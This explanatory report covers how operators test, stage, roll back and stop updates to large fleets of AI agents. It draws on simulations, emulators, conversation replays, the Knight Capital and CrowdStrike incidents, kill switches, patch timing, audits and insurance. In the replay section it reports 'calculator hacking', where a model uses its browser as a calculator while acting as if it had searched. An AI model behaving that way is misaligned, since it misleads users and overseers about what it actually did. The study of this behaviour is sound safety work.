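*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment of this kind, in which some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. The agents' performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply an advantage 10 to 30 times that of a better offer. This bias could easily make the results of a canary release misleading, because an update that made some sellers' agents reply faster would win them many sales from slower sellers. Once all sellers had the update, that advantage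 would disappear, but buyers' agents would still favour the first offer over a better one.

Researchers have checked some simulations against real behaviour. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) uses language models to repeat a classic economics experiment, the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Human traders tend to bring the price close to the point where supply meets demand, but the language models did so less reliably. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) compares a simulated market for datasets with transaction records from a real market.

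These checks matter most when models stand in for people. The auction result is a reason to avoid using language models to predict how human traders would behave. An operator testing its own fleet can simulate it with exact copies of the agents it will deploy, which makes part of the task easier. It still has to invent the customers, the outside services and other companies' agents, and the result depends on what it invents. In the simulated markets of Ross and colleagues, for example, more AI traders made prices better or worse depending on whether the information they received was true. Neither the auctions nor the data marketplace tests whether simulated results hold for a large fleet of agents in real use.

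A few hundred simulated agents can be enough if a failure depends on the share of agents with the update. For example, the tipping point in the retailer's refunds comes at about 11 percent whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. A small simulation is less reliable if a few agents have very many contacts, as a coordinating agent might. Trencséni found that in networks with such hubs, an effect could die away in a small network but grow without limit in a large one, even with the same influence per contact. The unlimited growth disappeared when each additional post a user saw had less influence than the one before. An operator should therefore run the simulation at several sizes to see whether the results change.

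### Emulating hundreds of computers on one

Some failures depend on the number of machines and have little to do with what the agents decide. For example, OpenAI had an outage in December 2024 when a new monitoring service that had worked in a small cluster overwhelmed large ones. Systems researchers can look for such faults without renting a large cluster.

*ScaleCheck*, by Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, examines 55 bugs that users reported in systems of 100 to 1,900 computers. In 52 of the bugs, the program worked through a list that grew with the system. One bug was in Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many computers, which regularly exchange messages about which of them are working. When a large cluster started up, the work of processing each message grew with the cube of the number of computers, so a cluster ten times as large needed a thousand times as much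 work per message. Messages piled up, and the computers began to declare one another dead by mistake. Extrapolating from a small cluster doesn't reveal such a bug if the small cluster has no symptoms.

ScaleCheck looks for these bugs in three steps:

1. It searches the program for loops over lists that grow with the system, so that engineers know which operations to test.
2. It runs the real code of hundreds of computers inside one process on a single machine, with shared queues and workers.
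3. If all the emulated computers would be busy at once, it replaces their heaviest calculations with a pause of the right length and supplies an answer recorded earlier.

The researchers ran up to 512 emulated computers on one PC with 16 processor cores. They reproduced ten known bugs and found four new ones. Without the third step, the results could be badly wrong. A real cluster of 256 computers had about 2,000 false alarms about dead machines, while emulation without that step had 21,000 because the emulated computers competed for the same processor. Emulation can therefore create failures as well as reveal them, so an operator has to compare its results with those from a real cluster at some size. Bugs of the kind the researchers studied are common. *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems*, a 2022 thesis, examines more than 350 from ten widely used systems.

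Two newer tools do something similar for the software that serves language models, which runs on chips that are expensive to rent for tests. *Revati* (Agrawal, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) runs the real serving code without the chips and moves a virtual clock forward by the time each calculation would have taken. Its predictions were within 5 percent of real performance, and the tests ran 5 to 17 times faster. *LLM-Emu* (Da, 2026) keeps the real queues and scheduling and replaces only the model's calculations. Its total output was within 2 percent of the real system's, but the wait for the first word of an answer was off by up to 10 percent because it depends on the state of the queue. Queues also matter most in an overload, so the emulator is least accurate there, though a 10 percent error would not hide a load far above capacity.

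An operator could use the canary's requests to estimate the load at full adoption, then send that load to the emulated service. But neither tool performs the model's real calculations, so neither returns real answers. The emulation can show that the service slows down, but not whether agents respond by waiting, trying again or switching to another tool.

### Replaying past conversations

A replay uses real requests instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user message. The candidate model writes the next reply. Another model checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, OpenAI can repeat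 the measurements on real traffic to see how accurate the replay's forecast was.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, released between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. In 13 comparable cases, a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. But the replay was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

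The replay's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay's technical setup and the real service. With an identical setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Operators should therefore replay conversations through the same harness and serving code that they will use for customers.

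Models rarely recognise the replay as a test, which gives it an advantage over invented tests. A model asked to classify conversations labelled about 5 percent of the replayed ones as tests, about the same as for real ones, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools have real effects. If the new version could use the real tools, it might do the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A third model tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often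 as by guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6 percent.

In the ChatGPT replays, the candidate writes only one reply, so the test doesn't show how users would respond or how a long conversation would develop. Like a small canary release, it also provides little evidence about very rare failures. Studying those requires methods like the ones used to forecast rare behaviour.

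A replay also can't show agents reacting to one another, however many conversations it includes, because everything before the new reply happened while the other agents were on an older version. In a replay of the retailer's refunds, the old version would have written the shared notes. In a replay of the overload, the recorded tool responses would come from a service with capacity to spare. The replay would show the new version's extra tool calls, but every simulated call would succeed.

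An operator can partly get around this by changing the recorded environment. It can replace the old notes with ones the new version wrote, or make the tools respond slowly and return errors. If the operator repeats this and adds each round's output to the next round's history, the replay becomes a simulation that starts from real requests.

### Which method for which failure

An operator can use replay, simulation and emulation before any customer has the update, and then make a whole region one of its rings.

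| Method | Common fault in each agent's own behaviour | Harm that grows steadily with adoption | Overload of a shared service | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from early rings | Yes, from the canary itself | Yes, if usage is stable and the rings are random | From requests per agent, but not from errors | Only if the control group has begun to change |
| Whole-group release | Yes | Yes, if the group deals mostly with itself | Only if the group has its own copy of the service | Yes, if the group has its own shared notes and enough time |
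| Simulated fleet | Only in situations someone has included | Yes, if the interactions are realistic | Only if the simulated service has realistic limits | Yes, if the simulation includes what agents copy from one another |
| Emulation of many computers | No | Only for technical load | Yes, given the right requests | No, if it depends on agents' decisions |
| Replay of past conversations | Yes, including some faults nobody expected | No | Only the extra requests per agent | No, unless the operator alters the history |

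## Stopping, undoing and rushing an update

Some faults get past every test and reach customers. The harm then depends on how long the operator takes to detect the fault, stop the affected agents, restore the old version and repair the damage.

Suppose the furniture retailer's new version pays a wrong refund in 2 percent of conversations, and the ring that has it handles 1,000 conversations an hour. Staff take six hours to notice the problem, ten minutes to halt the version and an hour to restore the old one. The agents pay about 123 wrong refunds before they are halted, and correcting these takes 41 hours of work at 20 minutes each. Halving the time to detect the problem would prevent 60 of these refunds, while halving the time to halt the version would prevent fewer than two. Restoring the old version adds no wrong refunds because the faulty agents are already off, but about 1,000 customers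 have to wait or speak to a person during that hour.

The slowest step in dealing with a faulty update varies. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes but needed ten days to bring nearly all the machines back online. OpenAI took about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery and one more to restore the previous version.

An operator can halt an update without switching everything off. It can stop sending the change to more agents, stop assigning new tasks to the faulty version, or remove one tool. Without the refund tool, the retailer's agents could still answer questions about deliveries. Ending a task halfway can do harm, for example if an agent has cancelled a customer's order for a blue sofa but not yet placed the order for a green one. The operator therefore needs a log of unfinished tasks so that staff can complete them.

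### What a rollback leaves behind

Lonkar notes that a rollback restores an agent's configuration, but some actions outside it can't be undone. In that paper, the configuration consists of the model, the prompts and policies, the memory, the tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the governance rules. An operator that restores only the model and the prompts leaves the agent with whatever the faulty version wrote to its memory.

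| What the faulty version did | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a customer wrong advice | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on it |
| Paid a wrong refund | Ask for the money back | Some customers won't return it |
| Disclosed private data | Tell the people affected | The recipient still has the data |
| Wrote false notes in shared memory | Delete or correct them | Decisions that other agents based on them |
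| Scheduled a future order | Cancel it, if someone finds it | Orders that nobody has found |

Restoring yesterday's copy of the memory would remove the false notes, but also every correct note written since then, such as a customer's new address. If each note is labelled with the version that wrote it, the retailer can delete only the faulty version's notes. This still misses some errors, because an agent on the old version may have read a false note and written another based on it, under the old version's label. To find those, the retailer needs a record of which notes each agent read before it wrote a new one.

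A delay before an irreversible action gives staff time to cancel it. If the retailer held every refund for six hours before sending the money, staff could cancel about 120 of the 123 wrong ones. Honest customers would also wait six hours longer, so the retailer might hold only large refunds, or only those that a new version has approved.

### Knight Capital's rollback

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital made a software fault worse by removing the new code, according to an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

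Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. It wrote new code for its router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" meant that the order belonged to the new programme on servers with the new code, but it switched on Power Peg on servers with the old code.

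Power Peg no longer worked properly. It used to count the shares it traded and stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight didn't discover the mistake during the staged release, presumably because no order carried the flag until the programme opened on 1 August. That day, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

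Staff had a chance to find the fault before trading began at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

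While looking for the cause, Knight's technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle what it will now receive, and by 1 August the orders had changed. Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders first or disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They might also have learned more safely by removing the code from one server and watching the result.

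Restoring the right code could not undo the effect on other investors, some of whom had received worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a disaster-recovery test after the market opened. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised the firm for reacting too narrowly to such events.

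Agents can have the same trouble, because a staged rollout runs two versions side by side. Suppose the retailer's old version treats a refund marked "open" as approved but unpaid, while the new version pays the refund at once and uses "open" to mean that the customer has not returned the furniture. Any old-version agent that picks up a case the new version left open will pay the customer a second time. This happens occasionally during a 1 percent canary, but after a rollback it happens with every such case, because the old version handles them all.

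A new label, such as "awaiting return", would avoid the confusion, provided the old version leaves alone any label it doesn't recognize. For larger changes, the retailer can split the update in two. It first releases a version that can read both kinds of record but still writes the old kind. It waits until the whole fleet has that version before releasing one that writes the new kind. It can then safely go back from the second release to the first, but not to the original version.

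### Restarting a million agents

Restarting a halted fleet can also cause problems. In the earlier overload example, a million agents each sent one request a minute to a service that could handle 1.2 million a minute. Suppose each agent sends 20 requests when it starts up, to load its instructions, notes and tool definitions. If all the agents start together, they send 20 million requests, which would take the service almost 17 minutes to answer. Retries could make the overload last much longer.

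Starting 10,000 agents a minute avoids this kind of surge, which prolonged Google's outage in June 2025. The whole restart takes 100 minutes. Near the end, the working agents make almost 1 million requests a minute and the starting ones make the other 200,000. The operator can cut the restart to about 36 minutes by starting 60,000 agents in the first minute, when the service is otherwise idle, and slowing down as more agents return to work. However, this leaves no spare capacity for customers who have been waiting.

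Agents that resume unfinished tasks may also repeat an action. If an agent is halted after paying a refund but before recording it, it may pay again after the restart. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number, so that the payments company can reject a second request with the same number.

### A stop command is also a change to the fleet

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike introduced an AI Kill Switch that companies can use to stop agents inside their own organisations. On its product page, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a feature that terminates malicious agents and prevents them from running again "across the organization", but warns that the page may include unreleased features. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the version available that day was more limited and blocked an agent's access to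 its AI models through a gateway, a program that the agent's requests pass through. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the computer where the agent runs, but gave no date.

A person has to decide both to cut off an agent with CrowdStrike's AI kill switch and to reinstate it, according to the CNBC article *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026). The switch leaves the agent's code in place. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, called the choice "very binary" because a company either kills the agent or doesn't. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the company as saying that only an authorised administrator can trigger the switch and that an audit trail records each use.

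An agent without a model can't choose its next step, but a script it has already started may keep running. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner quoted by Slashdot, called the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" and said it might not undo messages already sent, changes made to systems or payments begun. How well the switch works also depends on how soon someone notices the problem and which systems the product covers.

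A stop command sent to every copy at once is itself an unstaged change. A stop rule that wrongly matched a healthy agent could disable every copy of it, much as McAfee's faulty virus definition disabled working computers in 2010. Requiring a person's approval prevents some false alarms from stopping agents, but that person can also stop the wrong agent or too many agents. If agents can reach their models only through a shared gateway, they will also stop if the gateway fails.

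The operator can try the stop command on 1 percent of the agents for a minute before sending it to the rest, to check that the right agents stop and do so cleanly. The extra minute costs almost nothing if the fault causes a few wrong refunds an hour. But if the fault loses $10 million a minute, as Knight's did, the operator should stop everything immediately, even though this may stop more than necessary.

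A stop command also has to work on agents that are malfunctioning. CrowdStrike's usual repair method failed in July 2024 because it needed a working sensor. A stop command should therefore not depend on the agent to read and follow it. For example, revoking the agent's credentials for its tools works even if the agent does not respond to commands, as long as the tools check the credentials on every call.

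According to Slashdot, a US bill called the Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle (slow down) or suspend their models. Throttling is the most useful of these if a fault is doing limited harm and customers depend on the model.

### The case for speed

The arguments for staging hold only if the old version is safe to keep for a while. It isn't safe if the update repairs a security flaw that attackers can already use, and rolling back such an update would reopen the flaw.

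Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, an opinion article in Fortune, argues that organisations no longer have time to wait before installing patches. Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor at Vanderbilt University, was previously chief information officer of Chicago. There, and later at a hedge fund, he let patches "bake in" while other organisations installed them first and found any problems. He now calls this a luxury. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October. He expects such numbers to rise as AI models search for flaws. After AI helped to find flaws in the software behind most of the world's websites, the US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or go offline, and attackers were using the flaws within days.

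A patch can also help attackers. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a Google report on criminals who use language models and agents to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. Once the first ring has the patch, attackers may be able to study it and attack those still waiting for it. The danger is greater for software that customers install than for agents on an operator's own servers, where outsiders can't inspect the new files. But if the flaw is in a public software library, the library's maintainers may already have published the patch.

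Goldstein's argument is strong against waiting days or weeks for other people to find a patch's faults, but much weaker against installing the patch immediately on 1 percent of an operator's own fleet and checking the results for an hour. He also wants companies to spend as much on stability and security as on innovation, and wants a person who understands the system to approve what goes into production.

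### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, several large organisations suffered outages during a period of hurried security patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report the following dates and explanations:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | Partly a failure during a server upgrade, which Microsoft traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix |
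| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network, halting US departures for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking transactions, which were delayed | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance, during which the network went down |

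The Microsoft outage affected more than 450 million people, according to the Wall Street Journal article *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or resulted from a cyberattack. Microsoft also said AI and agents had not caused its outage.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage to security patching. He told Fox News that some systems had "not come back up" as expected after the patches that followed the October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The other explanations involve different kinds of work. Goldstein attributes that week's outages to an old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug, and calls them all routine work on live systems.

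The outages are good evidence that ordinary maintenance can stop a very large service, which is a reason to stage urgent patches too. They are weaker evidence that staging would have helped in these cases. Microsoft began deploying its network fix over the summer, so the defect had existed for months before the outage, and a longer wait might not have revealed it, as with the fault in CrowdStrike's sensor.

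Hurried patches may also be worse than ordinary ones. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at creating patches. If so, AI speeds up attackers more than the people who write patches, and operators face both more attacks and more faulty patches.

### How long an urgent patch should wait

Suppose an operator with a million agents receives an urgent patch that has a 1 percent chance of disabling every agent that gets it. If the operator releases the patch to the whole fleet immediately, the expected loss is 10,000 agents, although the actual loss will be either none or all of them.

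The alternative is to give the patch to 1 percent of the fleet first. A bad patch then disables only 10,000 agents, so if there is a 1 percent chance that the patch is bad, the expected loss is 100 agents. But attackers have more time to take over the other 990,000. If they take over 0.1 percent of the unpatched agents a day, they get 990 during a one-day wait, and the expected loss rises to 1,090. If they take over 2 percent a day, they get 19,800, and the expected loss rises to 19,900.

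| Unpatched agents lost to attackers per day | Immediate release | One hour at 1% | One day at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | about 140 | 1,090 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 510 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 925 | 19,900 |

So waiting a day does as much harm as releasing immediately if attackers take 1 percent a day. At 2 percent, waiting a day does about twice as much harm as releasing immediately, but waiting an hour does less than a tenth as much.

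The general rule is simple. Let N be the number of agents, q the chance that the patch is bad, f the share in the canary, a the share of unpatched agents that attackers take each day, and T the wait in days. The expected loss is qN for an immediate release and

qfN + (1 − f)NaT

for a staged one. The staged release loses fewer agents whenever aT is less than q. In words, waiting is worthwhile if attackers would take a smaller share of the agents during the wait than the chance that the patch is bad. The size of the canary cancels out of this comparison. With q at 1 percent, the longest worthwhile wait is ten days if attackers take 0.1 percent a day, and 12 hours if they take 2 percent.

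These sums are based on the assumptions that the canary always catches a bad patch and that losing an agent to an attacker is as bad as losing it to the patch. They also leave out the time needed to write a new patch if the first one fails, during which most of the fleet stays vulnerable. If attackers took 2 percent a day and a new patch took three days, that delay would add about 590 agents to the average loss from staging.

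A canary is less certain to catch a bad patch in an hour than in a day. If it catches a share d of bad patches, waiting is worthwhile only when aT is less than qd. Suppose that it catches 63 percent of them in the first hour, 63 percent of the remainder in the second hour, and so on. With attackers taking 2 percent a day, the average losses are then:

| Wait at 1% of the fleet | Average number of agents lost |
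|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | about 4,570 |
| 2.5 hours | about 2,980 |
| 6 hours | about 5,080 |
| 24 hours | 19,900 |

The best wait is about two and a half hours. Up to that point, each extra hour prevents more losses from bad patches than it adds from attacks. The detection rate is invented, but an operator could estimate its own from how soon it noticed past faults.

An hour is long enough to notice that agents have stopped working. If the fleet handles 10 million sessions a day, 1 percent of the fleet completes about 4,200 in an hour, and a clean result rules out faults that affect more than about 1 session in 1,400. It gives little evidence about whether the patch makes agents slightly too agreeable or fails only at the end of the month. The operator can release the patch on this limited evidence and keep comparing results afterwards. It can keep a small group on the old version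 for comparison only if it can isolate that group from attackers.

The two kinds of loss are rarely equal. An operator can often restart a disabled agent within minutes, but an attacker may use a captured one to steal data or money. If a captured agent is ten times as bad as a disabled one, a one-day wait is no better or worse than immediate release when attackers capture only 0.1 percent of agents a day. At 2 percent a day, an hour's wait leads to a loss equivalent to 8,350 disabled agents, which is still slightly better than immediate release. For agents that dispatch ambulances, being disabled could be worse than being captured, and a longer wait would then make sense.

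Attackers may also take over all unpatched agents at once, because identical agents share the same weakness. An average loss of 2 percent a day could mean a steady loss of 2 percent, or a 2 percent daily chance of losing every unpatched agent. In the second case, waiting an hour carries about a 1 in 1,200 chance of losing 99 percent of the fleet to attackers, compared with a 1 in 100 chance of losing all of it to a bad patch if the patch is released immediately.

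Releasing urgent patches to the whole fleet at once also becomes riskier the more often it is done. If an operator installs 50 patches a year this way, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of disabling the fleet, the chance of at least one failure during the year is about 40 percent.

The operator can sometimes gain time by making the unpatched agents harder to attack. If the flaw is in a tool that reads web pages, the operator can switch that tool off on those agents until they are patched. If this cuts the attackers' success rate from 2 percent a day to 0.1 percent, the average loss from a one-day stage falls from 19,900 agents to 1,090, but the unpatched agents go without the tool for that day.

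## Checking a vendor's release practice

For most customers, the vendor alone decides how long an update waits in its first ring. The furniture retailer had to write "unknown" in its inventory for two channels, the model vendor's serving code and safety filters. It can only fill those gaps by asking the vendor. Auditors and regulators lack the same information but have more power to insist on an answer.

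### What to ask for

| Ask for | A useful answer | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Every channel that can change the product, and which ones the vendor stages | A list that includes configuration, filters, prompts and off switches | "We stage all our releases", without a definition of a release |
| Ring sizes and bake times for each channel | Numbers of customers and sessions, and who is in the first ring | A first ring of staff, then everyone |
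| Stop rules | Measures and limits that the vendor wrote down before the release | A manager decides on the day |
| Records of halted releases | Dates, the measure that raised the alarm, and how many customers had the change | No halts in the past year |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of planned changes and a dated log of the rest | New behaviour under an unchanged model name |
| The right to delay a change or pin a version | A list of what the pin covers and what it leaves out | A pin for the model and silence about everything else |
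| A way to work without the agent | The date of the last drill and how much work staff got through | A plan that nobody has tried |

The last row is mostly the customer's responsibility. The retailer could switch its agent off during a quiet morning and see how many refunds its staff can handle.

The order of the rows matters. In early July 2024, CrowdStrike could have given good, truthful answers about early adopters and the right to stay a version behind if a customer had asked about sensor releases. The customer would have had to ask about channels to learn that CrowdStrike sent attack patterns to every machine at once by another route.

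An auditor can test the answers by taking a random sample of past changes and checking how each one was released. If all 60 changes in a sample went through the rings, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all changes skipped them. The sample has to be drawn from everything that reached customers, not from the release system's records, because those may omit changes that bypassed the system. An auditor who sampled only CrowdStrike's sensor releases would have seen excellent results but missed the content updates, which were not staged and made up almost all the changes that reached customers' machines.

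An auditor can also check how many releases the vendor has halted. Suppose 1 release in 100 has a fault that a canary can catch. A vendor with 300 releases a year then has only a 5 percent chance of getting through the year without a halt. If it reports none, probably either its earlier tests are unusually good or its canary isn't stopping faulty releases. The auditor can find out which by asking the vendor to put a harmless but deliberately faulty change into the first ring and seeing whether the canary halts it.

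### What the official texts ask for

The fullest official guidance is *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) three months after the outage. The ACSC (2024) cited the outage when it announced the guide, and CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google contributed to the text.

The agencies want every change to code and configuration to go through the same phases: planning, testing, use by the vendor's own staff, a canary release, and a controlled rollout with an emergency stop. They ask vendors to write down acceptable error rates and to have senior business leaders approve the emergency plans at least once a year. Customers should get notice of major updates, a public page showing the rollout's progress, and control over when updates arrive. The agencies also advise vendors to try to make their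 own deployment process fail under controlled conditions, and to treat near misses as real incidents. A vendor that follows this advice will have the records of halted releases that an auditor needs.

The guide is voluntary and doesn't specify how many devices each phase should cover or how long it should last. CISA, FBI and ACSC say that the right size and length will vary, and leave each vendor to set its own standard. An auditor can use the guide to show that a phase is missing, but not that one hour in the canary phase was too short.

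Microsoft has gone further with companies that make security software for Windows. In 2025 it made safe deployment a condition of membership in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership programme for these companies. Partners have to release updates gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. This is close to a direct requirement to stage releases, but it applies only to security products on Windows, so it doesn't help a customer of an AI agent.

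Two European Union laws cover software updates, but neither requires vendors to release them in rings. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, covers most products that contain software. It requires manufacturers to turn on automatic security updates by default where these are appropriate, and to let users opt out or postpone them temporarily. Under the AI Act, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way the original assessment did not foresee must have it assessed again. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are exempt. A new assessment can establish whether the changed system is acceptable, but it doesn't limit how many people receive the change on the first day. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk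 systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. According to a December Reuters report, they have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is still unclear whether those standards will cover staged release.

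### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

A customer can also sue a vendor after a bad release. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on 25 October 2024. In its complaint, as quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike sent out the update "without staged deployments" and installed it on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent. Delta's claims include breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud, a defective product and deceptive business practices.

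CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss Delta's lawsuit, but on 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could pursue much of it, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Gizmodo reports that her ruling on gross negligence relied on Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. For its trespass claim, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike had promised not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement allowed it to update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation.

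Reports conflict on which of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike the judge dismissed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. ch-aviation reports that the only claims not going forward were two that Delta had withdrawn, and that she thought the possible fraud deserved further review. Both report that the claims of gross negligence and computer trespass survived. The judge did not decide whether Delta's allegations are true, because at that stage a Georgia court dismisses a claim only if the claim is certain to fail.

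Delta puts its losses at about $500 million or more. In August 2024 CrowdStrike's lawyer wrote that the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive quoted by Security Management, says that most contracts with security vendors exclude or cap damages of this kind, so a customer can win and still recover very little. Proving gross negligence, a failure to take even slight care, may be Delta's best way around such a cap, since courts often refuse to let a contract excuse it. CrowdStrike can also dispute how much of the loss it caused, as it and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and on Delta's refusal of their help.

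In its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that the case was still in discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over evidence. Delta is therefore using a lawsuit to get the kind of release records that it could have obtained under a contract before the outage.

People without a contract have done worse so far. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a legal note in its March 2026 annual report, records that a federal court dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025 and that the passengers have appealed. A suit by shareholders ended for good in early 2026.

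The argument about a single computer works because CrowdStrike's fault was so easy to find. It would be much weaker against a vendor whose update passed a careful canary test but failed once it reached 40 percent of the fleet. The customer would then have to show that the vendor should have predicted the failure, for instance from the number of requests each agent sent in the first release ring.

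### Why insurers fear the shared fault

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 companies $1 million of cover each against harm by their AI agents, and each company has a 1 percent chance each year of claiming the full sum. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays out about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million, so annual premiums of $130 million are enough. If the companies all use one model, and a bad update makes them all claim in one year in a hundred, the average is still $100 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion, or 77 years of premiums.

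A single huge policy is less dangerous to an insurer than a fault in a model that many of its customers use. If one customer has $500 million of cover, the insurer knows the most it can lose and can pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Reinsurance works less well against a shared fault, because the reinsurer's other clients may have sold cover to users of the same model.

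Insurers call this accumulation risk, and many can't tell how much of it they have. Trout and colleagues say most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI agents or charge for them. About half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

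Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover from January 2026. Others sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's that can pay out if an AI model performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, which could happen after a bad update.

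Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they share incident data and build catastrophe models. The lead author's employer underwrites AI risks and would benefit from such a market. For now, they advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that they can't yet insure, such as losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. A customer's policy labelled "AI" could therefore cover isolated mistakes by its own agent but exclude losses from the vendor's bad update.

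An insurer may dispute a claim even when the policy seems to apply. In 2026 an insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed United Airlines nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

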